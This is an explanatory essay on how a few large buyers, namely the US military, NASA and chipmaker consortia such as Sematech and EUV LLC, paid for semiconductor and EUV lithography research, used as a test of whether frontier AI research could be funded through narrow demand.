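# How a few large buyers paid for chip and lithography research, and what that says about funding frontier AI

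## Can a few buyers pay for rising research costs?

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers have kept shrinking those components since the early 1960s, and nearly every round has taken more research and a more expensive factory than the one before. Sales to a broad public paid for much of this, but at several points a few buyers or a single government paid a large part of the cost. The American military was the main user of the first chips, and in 2012 the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

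The companies that train the most capable AI models also face steeply rising research costs, and it is unclear how widely people and firms will pay for their products. If adoption stays limited, these companies would have to rely on narrow demand, meaning a small number of buyers, however large each one is. Chipmaking looks like a precedent for funding research this way, but judging it requires some knowledge of how chips are made, why costs rise, and how customers' money reaches suppliers' research.

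### Making a chip

Chip manufacturing starts with a thin wafer of silicon. Engineers coat it with a chemical that softens where light strikes it, then project the circuit's pattern onto it with light. They wash off the soft areas, and a machine carves the exposed silicon with charged gas. Metal fills the grooves. Hacker explains in *How ASML took over the world* that the finished chip is a stack of such layers, which together connect billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

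Lithography is the step that prints a chip's pattern with light. The wavelength limits how small the pattern can be, because light spreads around objects smaller than its wavelength and blurs fine detail. For years chipmakers worked around this limit by exposing the same layer several times. With light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), they could print 22-nanometre features that way, but this added steps and left less clean edges. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses light of 13.5 nanometres and can replace three or four of those printing cycles with one.

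EUV light is hard to produce. The machine fires a laser at a falling droplet of liquid tin, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits the light. Nearly every solid material absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. Hacker puts the price of an EUV machine at more than $120 million. *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), gives a price of over $400 million for the next generation, High-NA EUV, which has larger optics and prints finer detail.

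Lithography machines are only some of the equipment in a chip factory, or fab. A typical fab has 1,200 tools, each costing millions of dollars, and takes about $10 billion and three to five years to build, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. The building itself accounts for only 20% to 30% of the total cost, according to Quartz (2026), and much of that is spent on air filtering, exhaust and ultra-pure water.

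Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, compared the chip business to selling real estate. In *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006), he estimated that finished silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the industry. If the price per acre hardly changes, firms can offer customers more by packing more onto each acre. A firm that falls behind the leading edge, the most advanced generation in production, has both higher costs and slower products, a combination Moore called "competitively catastrophic". So firms bought the next set of machines even when, as he noted, capital costs were rising faster than revenue.

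### Rock's law

Moore's law began as a 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and Moore changed the interval to two years in 1975. Under Rock's law, the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. The economics blog Conversable Economist reports that Moore credited this observation to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, applied the four-year doubling to the cost of semiconductor tools, not to whole fabs.

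The law has costs doubling every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. Measured growth has been slower. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a journal article by the economist Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth (following a 2018 working paper with the same title), found that the investment needed for a leading-edge fab had risen 11% a year over 25 years. With the cost of developing the manufacturing process included, the rise was 13% a year from 2001 to 2014. At 11%, a cost doubles in about six and a half years. Over 25 years, growth of 19% a year multiplies a cost about 76 times, while growth of 11% multiplies it about 14 times.

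A longer comparison gives a growth rate in between. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalled that Intel set up its development work, its factory and all its equipment on its first $3 million, which by 1997 would not buy one tool. ICLE puts the cost of an advanced fab today at $10 billion to $20 billion. That is growth of 15% to 17% a year from Intel's founding in 1968 to 2025. The comparison is rough because modern fabs process far more silicon, and size has a large effect on cost. Moore's 1997 figures were about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion for a plant that started 5,000 wafers a week, and $2 billion to $2.5 billion for one twice as large. Rock's law is best taken as a rule of thumb that gets the direction right but probably overstates the recent pace.

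The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Thompson and Spanuth attribute it overwhelmingly to lithography. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimates that lithography tools make up only about 22% of spending on wafer-processing equipment, and accuses ASML of overstating the share. If that 22% held for leading-edge fabs, lithography could not explain much more than a fifth of the increase in equipment cost. But the estimate covers fabs of all kinds, and the most advanced ones may well spend a larger share on lithography.

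### What a sale has to cover

Research cost, capital expenditure and unit cost are easy to confuse. Research cost is what a firm spends to find out how to make the next generation of chips, and the firm pays it once, however many chips it then sells. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as fabs and machines. Unit cost is the cost of the silicon, chemicals, power and labour needed to make one more chip.

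Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the cost of a new plant at $7 billion and the cost of designing a new generation and bringing it into production at roughly the same. A company's yearly spending can be split quite differently. TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips other firms design), had capital expenditure of about $29 billion in 2024 and spent $6.4 billion on research, by ICLE's figures. One likely reason is that a firm develops a process once and then installs it in several plants.

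Chip sellers sometimes charge less than the full cost. In an interview with Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore described what memory makers do in a slump: they have already paid for the plant, so they keep it running and sell at any price above the cost of one more chip. That works for a year or two. If it went on, nobody would be paying for the plant or for the research behind it. Over the life of a generation the sums have to satisfy

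N × (p − c) ≥ K + R

where N is the number of units sold, p the price, c the unit cost, K the capital expenditure and R the research cost. Investors can advance K and R, but they do so because they expect purchases later. A government can make a grant, in which case taxpayers stand in for the customers.

The number of buyers doesn't appear in this formula. Ten customers can cover R as well as ten million can if they pay enough, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out the narrow-demand argument. Having few customers does make the seller's position riskier. When a few customers supply most of a seller's revenue, which analysts call customer concentration, losing one can leave R unpaid, and each customer knows this when negotiating the price. If research costs keep growing at anything like Rock's rate, a few buyers also need to get an enormous amount of value from the product every year.

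### How buyers' money reaches research

Buyers most commonly fund research through ordinary purchases at a high margin. In the 2000s ASML could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon, its Japanese rival, got $30 million for a comparable one, according to Hacker, and a premium of that size leaves money for research. Customers can also order early or pay before delivery. An early order brings in no cash by itself, but it can persuade a board or a bank to finance the work. A buyer whose commitment makes an investment possible is called an anchor customer. Customers can also pay for research directly or buy shares in the supplier. They often do both, and either or both is usually called co-investment. For example, chipmakers bought shares in the Extreme Ultraviolet Limited Liability Company, a research company that Intel led from 1997, and got first refusal on the resulting machines.

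How much of buyers' money reaches research depends on how they pay. Suppose a toolmaker sells ten machines a year at $100 million each. Parts and labour cost $60 million a machine, which leaves $400 million a year. The toolmaker uses $250 million of that for buildings, service staff, taxes and dividends, and $150 million for research, so 15 cents of each dollar customers pay goes to research.

One customer wants faster progress and has another $100 million to spend. If it orders an eleventh machine, the toolmaker needs $60 million to build it and has at most $40 million to add to research. If the customer pays two years ahead, the toolmaker holds the whole $100 million for a while but still has to spend $60 million building the machine. A direct research contribution can add all $100 million to research, provided the toolmaker doesn't cut its own research budget. If the customer buys new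 shares, research could receive anything from zero to $100 million, because the board may prefer to repay debt or buy out other shareholders. A large order book is therefore weak evidence of large research funding.

### The argument and its main rival

The argument tested here is that frontier AI research could keep growing more expensive, and still be funded, without wide adoption. It rests on a comparison with chipmaking, which advanced through periods when a few buyers paid much of the cost because better chips were worth a great deal to them. Those buyers did not wait for public demand to catch up. Frontier AI also has rich potential buyers, such as governments and large technology companies.

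Moore recalled that in 1965 chips cost too much for commercial systems and went mostly into expensive machines like the Minuteman missile. Thompson and Spanuth also begin their history with a few high-value uses in the military and in space.

They see that as only the start of a longer cycle, and describe computing as a general purpose technology, a product useful in so many trades that sales and improvement feed each other for decades. Early buyers finance a better product, which draws in more buyers, who finance the next round. By their count, the market grew to more than two billion personal computers, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and new fabs in a decade. Moore made the same point in 1997, when he said that progress had needed a "phenomenally elastic market", one able to absorb a hundred million times as many transistors over a few decades. ICLE's figures fit this account.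 Research and capital spending by American chip companies rose from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, but stayed near 30% of sales throughout.

On this view, even the famous large buyers were mostly passing along their customers' money. A chipmaker buys a lithography machine because somebody will buy the chips, which economists call derived demand. TSMC, for example, made its first chip for Apple in 2014, and Hacker describes Apple, by then TSMC's largest customer, pressing for performance that the existing machines could not deliver. TSMC worked closely with ASML to get EUV ready for production, and phones with EUV-printed chips were on sale by the end of 2019. ASML had very few customers for these machines, but the many people who bought phones ultimately helped pay for them.

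Mass demand did not cover all the costs either. Thompson and Spanuth compare the 13% yearly rise in fixed costs with a chip market that grew only 5% a year. They argue that firms leaving the market made up much of the difference, since each exit left more sales for the survivors. They calculate that if the remaining firms had shared the market equally, exits would have raised each one's share by about 14% a year. Those gains stop once no more firms can leave.

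The two views are partly compatible. TSMC could be passing on phone buyers' money and still be indispensable, because it committed itself years before those phones existed. But that helps the case for AI only if AI is eventually widely adopted. The argument under test is meant to hold even without wide adoption, so the useful precedents are buyers who wanted the chips for themselves, as the American military did.

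A narrow market can pay for a specialised chip, but that doesn't show it could pay to develop the process used to make the chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that producing a specialised chip on leading-edge technology cost about $80 million in 2018. If the chip ran 100 times faster than a general-purpose one, they estimate that sales of 15,000 to 83,000 units could justify that cost, depending on how quickly general-purpose chips were improving. But this assumes the manufacturing process already exists, and that process cost billions to develop, most of it paid by buyers of ordinary chips.

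### Which cases to count

Using chips as a guide to AI means reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. The choice of cases can determine the estimate. Chipmaking is one of the most successful industries in history, so an estimate based on it alone will be optimistic. Thompson and Spanuth give a less successful example, the electric motor. In the 1910s, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive various household appliances. If it had improved as fast as computer chips later did, it might have become the standard part inside all of them. Motors, like chips, had buyers from the start, but the universal motor didn't improve that fast, and manufacturers went back to using a different motor for each job.

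The same problem arises within chipmaking as survivorship bias, the error of judging from successes because the failures have dropped out of view. In 2002–2003, 25 manufacturers had a leading-edge fab. By 2014–2016 there were four, and one of them, GlobalFoundries, later gave up on the next generation. All 25 had customers, and some presumably had loyal and wealthy ones, but a history of TSMC and ASML would leave most of these manufacturers out. It could also miss failed technologies such as lithography with 157-nanometre light, which the industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on before Nikon abandoned it in 2005. Many firms found it cheaper to close their fabs and have a foundry make their chips, so not every exit was a failure of funding. Still, a fair count has to include the research that large buyers supported but that never reached a factory.

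## The US government as buyer of integrated circuits, 1958–1988

The American armed forces and NASA, which wanted integrated circuits for their own missiles and spacecraft, come closest to fitting the narrow-demand argument. For about three years they bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms sold, but they did not pay for the invention.

### Two inventions made with company money

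Military electronics often broke down in the 1950s. A 1952 study found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment worked unsatisfactorily because of problems with vacuum tubes, the glass components that transistors later replaced. Transistors failed less often, but designers then put so many parts into each system that breakdowns increased again, many of them in the wiring between parts. Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, realised that he could make the other components from the same material as the transistors, and he showed a working circuit on 28 August 1958. He had no government funding but knew that the government was interested, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in the chip industry.

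Kilby's circuits still needed hand-fitted wires. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian firm, filed a patent for a circuit that didn't need them. He laid metal connections over a protective layer of silicon dioxide, so a factory could make the whole circuit in one sequence of steps. Fairchild had its first robust working circuits in September 1960 and put them on sale in March 1961.

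Meanwhile the armed services paid for other ways to shrink electronics. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Tinkertoy, which stacked small parts into modules that machines could assemble. Tinkertoy worked, but better transistors had made it obsolete by the time the project ended. The Army spent $26 million on a successor, the Micromodule, between 1957 and 1963. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", in which a single block of material would do the job of a whole circuit without any regions that matched the old components, and hired Westinghouse to develop the idea in 1959. The integrated circuit didn't fit any of these programmes.

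The Air Force nevertheless claimed much of the credit. In the foreword to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a report from about 1965, General Bernard Schriever attributed the "birth and explosive growth" of the technology to Defense Department policy, his own command's management and industry's response. The history printed after his foreword supports a smaller claim. Texas Instruments showed its circuits to the Air Force only after it had working models. The Air Force then gave the company $1.15 million to design and build silicon circuits for particular functions, and afterward paid for work on production methods. Fairchild developed its first circuits without government support, though the general rush of activity spurred it on.

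### Apollo and Minuteman

Private customers were sceptical. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. Such doubts were reasonable because the first chips were slow, replaced only a handful of parts each and cost many times as much as those parts. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* lists missiles and spacecraft among the few uses where low weight and power consumption were worth the price.

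NASA had hired the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design, already knew Kilby's work. The Navy had paid for 64 Texas Instruments circuits, at $1,000 each, for him to evaluate in an earlier missile project, but the firm made them by hand and did not deliver them until 1962, too late for that project. Hall's laboratory ordered 100 circuits from Fairchild in February 1962, at $43.50 each, and had them within days. EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* (2024) dates a second order, for 200 circuits at $29.10 each, to April, and a third, for 1,000, to about five weeks later.

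That December Hall recommended integrated circuits for the Apollo computer, and NASA agreed. Rival computer makers protested that nobody had proved the chips reliable. Hall answered by building all the computer's logic from one kind of chip, so the laboratory could test very large numbers of identical parts. Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, puts the purchases for the first version of the computer, Block I, at nearly 200,000 circuits at an average of $20 to $30 each. That comes to about $4 million to $6 million.

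The Air Force wanted Minuteman II, an improved version of its intercontinental missile, to have more range without a lighter payload or any loss of reliability. It could either develop new rocket motors, which would have taken a long and costly programme, or make the electronics smaller and lighter. The Autonetics division of North American Aviation, the contractor for the guidance system, proposed to shrink the electronics by using integrated circuits. Texas Instruments won a contract to design custom chips for the missile in the autumn of 1962. The missile programme soon became a bigger customer than the spacecraft programme. *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (BusinessWeek, April 1965) reported that a division of North American Aviation had ordered $16 million of integrated circuits, around three times the cost of all the Block I chips.

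### How large the government's purchases were

The usual source for the size of this market is a series that the economist John Tilton published in 1971 and that Slomovic reprints. The last column below is the total minus the federal figure.

| Year | Total US shipments ($ million) | Federal purchases ($ million) | Federal share | All other purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
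| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Tilton estimated the federal figures for 1962 to 1964 and the total for 1962, so the 100% at the top is an estimate. The 1962 total looks about right. Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (1963), written only months later, put 1962 sales below $5 million.

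From 1962 to 1968 federal purchases grew by about 75% a year on average, while the whole market grew by about 110%. The government's share therefore fell by almost two-thirds, even though its spending rose nearly thirtyfold. These averages make federal growth look stronger than it was, because both start from a tiny base. After 1964 federal purchases rose by a fairly steady $17 million to $22 million a year. Other buyers' purchases rose from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968, overtaking the government's in 1967.

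In the three years when the government was almost the only customer, it spent about $54 million. Over all seven years it bought $402 million of the $828 million of circuits sold, just under half. Government demand sustained the industry alone only briefly and at a small scale, and computer makers then accounted for much of the growth. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, and IBM shipped its first in 1969.

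### The fall in chip prices

Air Force Systems Command put sales at about 2 million circuits in 1964, four times the 1963 number, and expected 8 million in 1965 and 27 million in 1966. Dividing Tilton's sales totals by these counts gives an average price of about $32 in 1963, $20 in 1964, $10 in 1965 and $5.50 in 1966. The 1965 and 1966 prices are less certain because they divide actual sales by forecast counts. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) gave a lower 1963 price, $20, and projected a fall to $1 by 1970. In May 1964 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked whether a price war had begun.

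A learning curve, the fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows, can account for most of this drop in price. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, cites Tilton's finding that costs fell 20% to 30% with each doubling of cumulative output. By the Air Force's counts, cumulative output rose from roughly 0.5 million at the end of 1963 to 10.5 million at the end of 1965, or about 4.4 doublings. Costs should then have fallen to between 21% (0.7^4.4) and 37% (0.8^4.4) of their starting level. The average price fell to about 31%, which is within that range. This is a rough check, because prices are not costs and the unit counts are approximate.

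A popular claim, made by Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, is that Apollo consumed 60% of American integrated circuit production in 1963. That can't be right by value if Tilton's total of $16 million in industry shipments that year is correct. Block I chips cost at most $6 million altogether, so Apollo's share would have been 38% or less even if every Block I chip had arrived in 1963. By number of chips, the share is about 40%, or 200,000 out of about half a million. EEJournal also gives 40%, though only "at one point". Neither 60% nor 40% describes the whole decade. A safer claim, from the museum's own timeline, is that Apollo was the largest user until Minuteman II overtook it in 1965.

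### How the purchases helped suppliers

Slomovic explains the effect of these orders with a list of mechanisms from a 1982 study by the economist Richard Levin. Levin was writing about procurement, meaning ordinary purchases of finished chips. His mechanisms differ enough that each needs its own evidence.

Government agencies were willing to pay high prices for the first units, which gave firms a reason to enter the business and make the initial investment. In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a business-history paper on the military and microcircuits from 1940 to 1965, describes the armed services as a growing and "price-insensitive" customer. The military premium raised the price p in the formula N × (p − c) ≥ K + R, but not all of it was margin, because military buyers also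 demanded higher quality, which raised the unit cost c.

Large orders also lowered the cost of each chip by letting firms learn from making them. Fairchild's original process damaged the silicon during a long step in a very hot furnace, so few chips on each wafer worked. That was good enough for small introductory quantities but produced too few chips for Apollo. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested a newer way of growing layers of silicon on the wafer, and the yield, the share of chips that work, rose more than 25-fold. A wafer costs about the same to process whether ten chips on it work or 250, so the higher yield greatly reduced the cost of each good chip. Fairchild might have found the fix anyway, but Apollo's orders made the problem urgent.

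A third benefit was progress payments, which the government makes as work advances instead of on delivery. Suppliers didn't have to finance the whole job themselves, and they were less likely to bear the cost if the technology disappointed. The Army had gone further in 1956, when it committed $14 million to improving transistor production. It paid for all the engineering design and development (part of R), and the twelve firms involved paid for the equipment and plant space (K).

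Levin also cited the detailed feedback that military users gave. NASA made Hall's laboratory test the new chips rigorously and inspect its suppliers' methods and factories, so the manufacturers learned quickly what was failing. The Air Force's exacting requirements had a similar effect, pushing firms towards technical targets that no commercial buyer was yet setting.

The last mechanism, second-sourcing, is a policy of having at least two firms make the same part. It spread know-how between companies because one had to learn the other's design. New firms often welcomed it, since a small company could reassure customers about a new chip by letting a larger firm make it too, or earn money by copying an established chip while it looked for a market of its own. To find extra suppliers for Apollo, Hall placed orders with Motorola, Signetics, Texas Instruments, Transitron and Westinghouse, but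 only Transitron delivered on time.

The policy also turned out to protect the buyer. By the time NASA needed chips for Block II, the version of the computer that flew on every crewed mission, the leading firms were short of capacity and had more attractive orders to fill. The computer maker Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million circuits of a new type from Fairchild, while all of Block II needed about 800,000. Within about three years, NASA had gone from being the industry's anchor customer to being an inconvenience to Fairchild, the firm that had depended on it most. Philco, which the Ford Motor Company had bought in 1961, licensed Fairchild's designs, quoted a lower price and set aside a production line in Pennsylvania. It made most of the Block II chips, and Fairchild collected royalties.

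### What the research money bought

Levin's mechanisms all concern purchases or production. Direct research funding has a poorer record. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which concluded that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. Companies or individuals developed and patented nearly all of them without government research money. Defence-funded work also produced far fewer patents than commercial work, and a smaller proportion of its patents had any commercial use.

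According to Mowery, federal funds covered nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research spending in the late 1950s. Most of the money went to established electronics companies. Newer firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received 22% of federal research contracts in 1959 but accounted for 63% of semiconductor sales. Westinghouse is the clearest example of an established company whose federal support did not lead to commercial success. It was the Air Force's chosen partner for molecular electronics and once claimed to be among the largest makers of integrated circuits, but Elektronik (1970) reports that it never made a profit on them and had stopped production the year before.

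Counting inventions misses some of what the research contracts did. They also paid engineers to turn laboratory devices into products, trained people, and showed companies which problems the military cared about. Slomovic points out that the three services' different approaches also amounted to a hedge, though a fourth approach won. Still, the government was much better at rewarding companies for working chips than at choosing who would invent them.

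Mowery compares the prospect of large procurement contracts to a prize. The buyer indicates what it wants and roughly what it will pay, and companies spend their own money trying to produce it. If they fail, the taxpayer owes nothing. This suits a buyer that can describe its needs precisely, as the missile designers could with weight, temperature and failure rates. It also requires companies that can afford to lose what they spend, and Kilby's first circuits were cheap enough for a medium-sized firm to take that risk.

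Accounts differ on whether firms were also aiming at a market larger than the military. Slomovic, citing Levin, writes that Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when Kilby did his work. Mowery says that the company knew the circuit's commercial potential from the start, and notes that it soon built a small demonstration computer from the new chips. If Mowery is right, expected mass demand was already helping to pay for research before anyone outside the government had bought a chip, and even the industry's purest case of narrow demand was partly a bet on sales to the general public. The likeliest reading seems to be that Texas Instruments planned for the military as its first customer and the public as a later one, which would reconcile the two accounts.

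Mowery also cites the economist Franco Malerba's comparison with Britain. American support was much larger and focused on development work inside companies. Britain was cutting back its missile programmes just as the United States was expanding its own, and European governments sent more of their money to public and university laboratories, where few projects led to commercial products. The comparison supports the view that purchases and development contracts mattered, but it cannot separate their effects from those of the many other advantages American electronics firms had, including a far larger home market for computers.

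Slomovic doubted that there was a clear answer to whether the integrated circuit industry would have appeared without the government, since military uses led firms to look for commercial ones and commercial products then made new military uses possible. She found it tempting to say that it would have, perhaps a few years later, because telephone exchanges and computers would eventually have needed such components. According to an EEJournal article, the delay could have been as long as a decade, but both estimates are guesses.

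### A small customer with special needs

By 1978 governments bought only about 10% of American integrated circuits, on Mowery's figures. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes the Defense Department as a major buyer in both the 1960s and the 1970s, but that fits the 1960s much better. Federal spending on semiconductors of all kinds had still risen in most years. It was $536 million in 1977, more than twice as much as in 1960, when the federal share of the market peaked at 48%.

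The armed forces were also a difficult customer. They needed chips that could withstand extremes of temperature and radiation, and they required suppliers to prove reliability through a strict and very specific procedure. They wanted firms to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, long after commercial customers had moved on to better ones. Their orders rose and fell unpredictably. Commercial chipmakers tolerated these demands when the military was most of the market, but by the late 1970s many preferred to avoid military work, and military equipment was falling behind.

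The Defense Department responded in 1979 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, or VHSIC. It paid for the research instead of relying on purchases to get companies to develop the chips it wanted. The first estimate was about $200 million, and by 1988 the cost was approaching $1 billion. Nine contractors did preliminary studies in 1980. Six then designed and made chips with features of 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and each also received $15 million to raise its yield. In 1984 the department chose IBM, Honeywell and a team of TRW and Motorola to develop 0.5-micron chips, with $60 million each over three years.

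The VHSIC contractors put in about $300 million of their own, or roughly one dollar for every three from the government. Slomovic thinks they probably expected to earn it back in commercial markets. But the Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted their sale and the publication of the methods behind them. It also wanted the technology to spread among defence contractors, including firms that had not taken part. The participants wanted to sell to anyone without having to help their rivals. IBM avoided some of this sharing by combining its VHSIC work with its own technology, which the government could not make it share.

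Several companies stayed out of VHSIC, including Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, which gave the likely security restrictions as a reason. Firms aiming at the mass market were making similar progress without the government's money or conditions. In 1988 Intel was about to release its 80486 processor, developed for ordinary computers, with more than a million transistors and 1-micron features. General Electric paid for a similar programme itself and was only about a year behind VHSIC.

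The programme met its early technical goals. All six contractors in the first main phase delivered working systems, although only IBM, which had promised a single chip, did so on schedule. But by 1988 only one weapon system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards that used the chips, even though the department had set up a special effort to fit VHSIC chips into existing equipment. The contractors blamed weapons managers, who did not want to risk untried parts that still cost more than the old ones. The Air Force and NASA had taken that kind of risk in the early 1960s to gain range and save weight. Slomovic suggests that officials had since become more cautious because a failure meant a budget overrun and bad publicity.

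Later opinions of VHSIC differ. Carlson, in *With All Due Respect, It's the Process, Stupid*, calls it a wise investment against Japanese competition and quotes the programme's final report of September 1990, which gives much of the credit to design tools. One of these was a hardware description language, a notation for describing a chip's design so that software can check it before the chip is made. The language could well have been worth more than the chips themselves, but the report was the programme's assessment of its own work. The Defense Department's Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) was concerned about the work VHSIC displaced. VHSIC had absorbed nearly all of the department's research money for silicon technology in the 1980s, and most of that support ended when the programme did.

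VHSIC is a useful contrast with Apollo because the US government was again the buyer and spent more, but the commercial market had changed. In 1962 a government order for a few thousand chips gave a chipmaker experience it couldn't get elsewhere. In the 1980s chipmakers could get far more experience and revenue from makers of personal computers than from the government.

### Sematech

Japanese firms' share of world chip production rose from about 18% in 1978 to 30% in 1985, and American chipmakers asked Washington for help. In 1988, as part of its response, the government began funding Sematech, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The government contributed $100 million a year and the member companies $150 million. The fourteen members included IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments and Motorola, and Noyce, the co-inventor of the integrated circuit, became chief executive.

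Sematech aimed to improve manufacturing through better yields, finer features, better factory equipment and progress on X-ray lithography. The government did not buy chips from it, and nothing it made was meant for a particular weapon. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, which had turned down VHSIC, both joined, probably because Sematech's research served the commercial market they already sold to. Other companies, including foreign ones, could buy the results after two years. An essay in American Affairs describes government involvement in semiconductors as a series of focused interventions, at first for national defence and more recently for economic advantage. Sematech was clearly an economic intervention, although Congress was worried enough about military needs that Pentagon oversight was under discussion.

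By then, the consortium's combined $250 million a year was only a little more than the cost of one first-rate memory chip plant, which Slomovic put at about $200 million in 1988 and expected to reach $300 million or more within a few years. If members did not cut their own laboratories to pay their dues, sharing research could get more out of the money, because the fourteen firms no longer had to solve the same problem separately.

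Slomovic, writing in Sematech's first year, thought it too early to judge the consortium. Industry observers feared that the government would try to steer the research because it was paying so much of the cost, while people in government feared that the resulting processes and designs would not meet military specifications. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, finds that the efforts of these decades were a variety of measures by Congress and the executive branch rather than a single national policy. Sematech's lasting novelty may have been that competing chipmakers and the government jointly paid for manufacturing research that none of them intended to sell as a product.

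## Chipmakers pay national laboratories for EUV research, 1997–2011

In 1997 Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Motorola, all of which had joined Sematech, formed a company to pay for research on EUV lithography. Nobody yet knew how to build a production machine, and the first phones with EUV-printed chips did not go on sale until 22 years later.

### Why EUV took so long

Air absorbs EUV light too, so an EUV machine needs a vacuum as well as mirrors in place of lenses. Each mirror has a coating of many thin layers that reflects at most 70% of the light, according to the newsletter writer Winston, who counts about eleven reflections between the source and the wafer. At 70% per mirror, about 2% of the light reaches the wafer (0.7^11). At 60%, less than 0.4% would, so small gains in the coatings mattered a great deal.

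The source therefore has to be very bright. According to *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML (Hofman 2022), the machines needed 250 watts of EUV light to print 125 wafers an hour. Suppose a machine costs $120 million and runs 8,000 hours a year for five years. It then costs $3,000 an hour, or $24 per wafer at that speed. With a 10-watt source, it would expose five wafers an hour at $600 each, if speed is proportional to power. A weak source could prove that the principle worked, but no chipmaker could have made money with it.

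The vacuum and the light also contaminated the mirrors, because some materials release gases in a vacuum and EUV light is energetic enough to break chemical bonds. According to Sandia's *Decades of innovation*, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories could allow no more than several atomic layers of contamination on the optics. They also had to keep the mask, which carries the circuit pattern and in an EUV machine is itself a mirror, almost free of particles. Lennie Klebanoff, who led that work, compared the standard to allowing nothing bigger than a basketball on the continental United States.

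Chipmakers also needed new photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and new instruments for inspecting masks. A factory could not use any of these parts until they all worked.

### Public money and its end

EUV research began with mirrors for X-ray telescopes and microscopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, read about their new layered coatings and used them to focus EUV images. His audience was sceptical when he reported this in 1986, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government the same year, and reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron.

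Scientists in the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a complete EUV system in 1988. In a report for Congress, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) trace the technology to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme of the 1980s. The Department of Energy, which owns Livermore and Sandia, paid for the research and from 1994 ran it as a national programme. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research inside the company in 1992.

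The Energy Department then withdrew its funding, probably in 1996. VerWey attributes the decision to wider cuts in the department's budget but gives no year. Schacht and McLoughlin date the chipmakers' agreement with the laboratories to March 1997, and the laboratories' negotiator said it took four months to reach, so talks must have begun in late 1996, when the department's funding was presumably already in doubt.

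It is less certain that the research would have ended without the chipmakers' money. Gordon Moore said at the launch that the laboratories would otherwise have dropped it. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) goes further and claims that EUV research in the United States would have stopped around 1997. Chuck Gwyn headed the consortium, and both he and Moore had reason to stress its importance. But *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), in the trade magazine Solid State Technology, supports their main point, reporting that Congress had declined to support the programme.

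The federal government still paid for some lithography research through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran an advanced lithography programme from 1991 to 2005 and estimated its total cost at $1 billion. The programme covered several methods, so that total does not show how much the government spent on EUV.

### What the chipmakers paid and received

The chipmakers' new company, the Extreme Ultraviolet Limited Liability Company (EUV LLC), signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory may accept a company's money, staff and equipment but may not give the company money.

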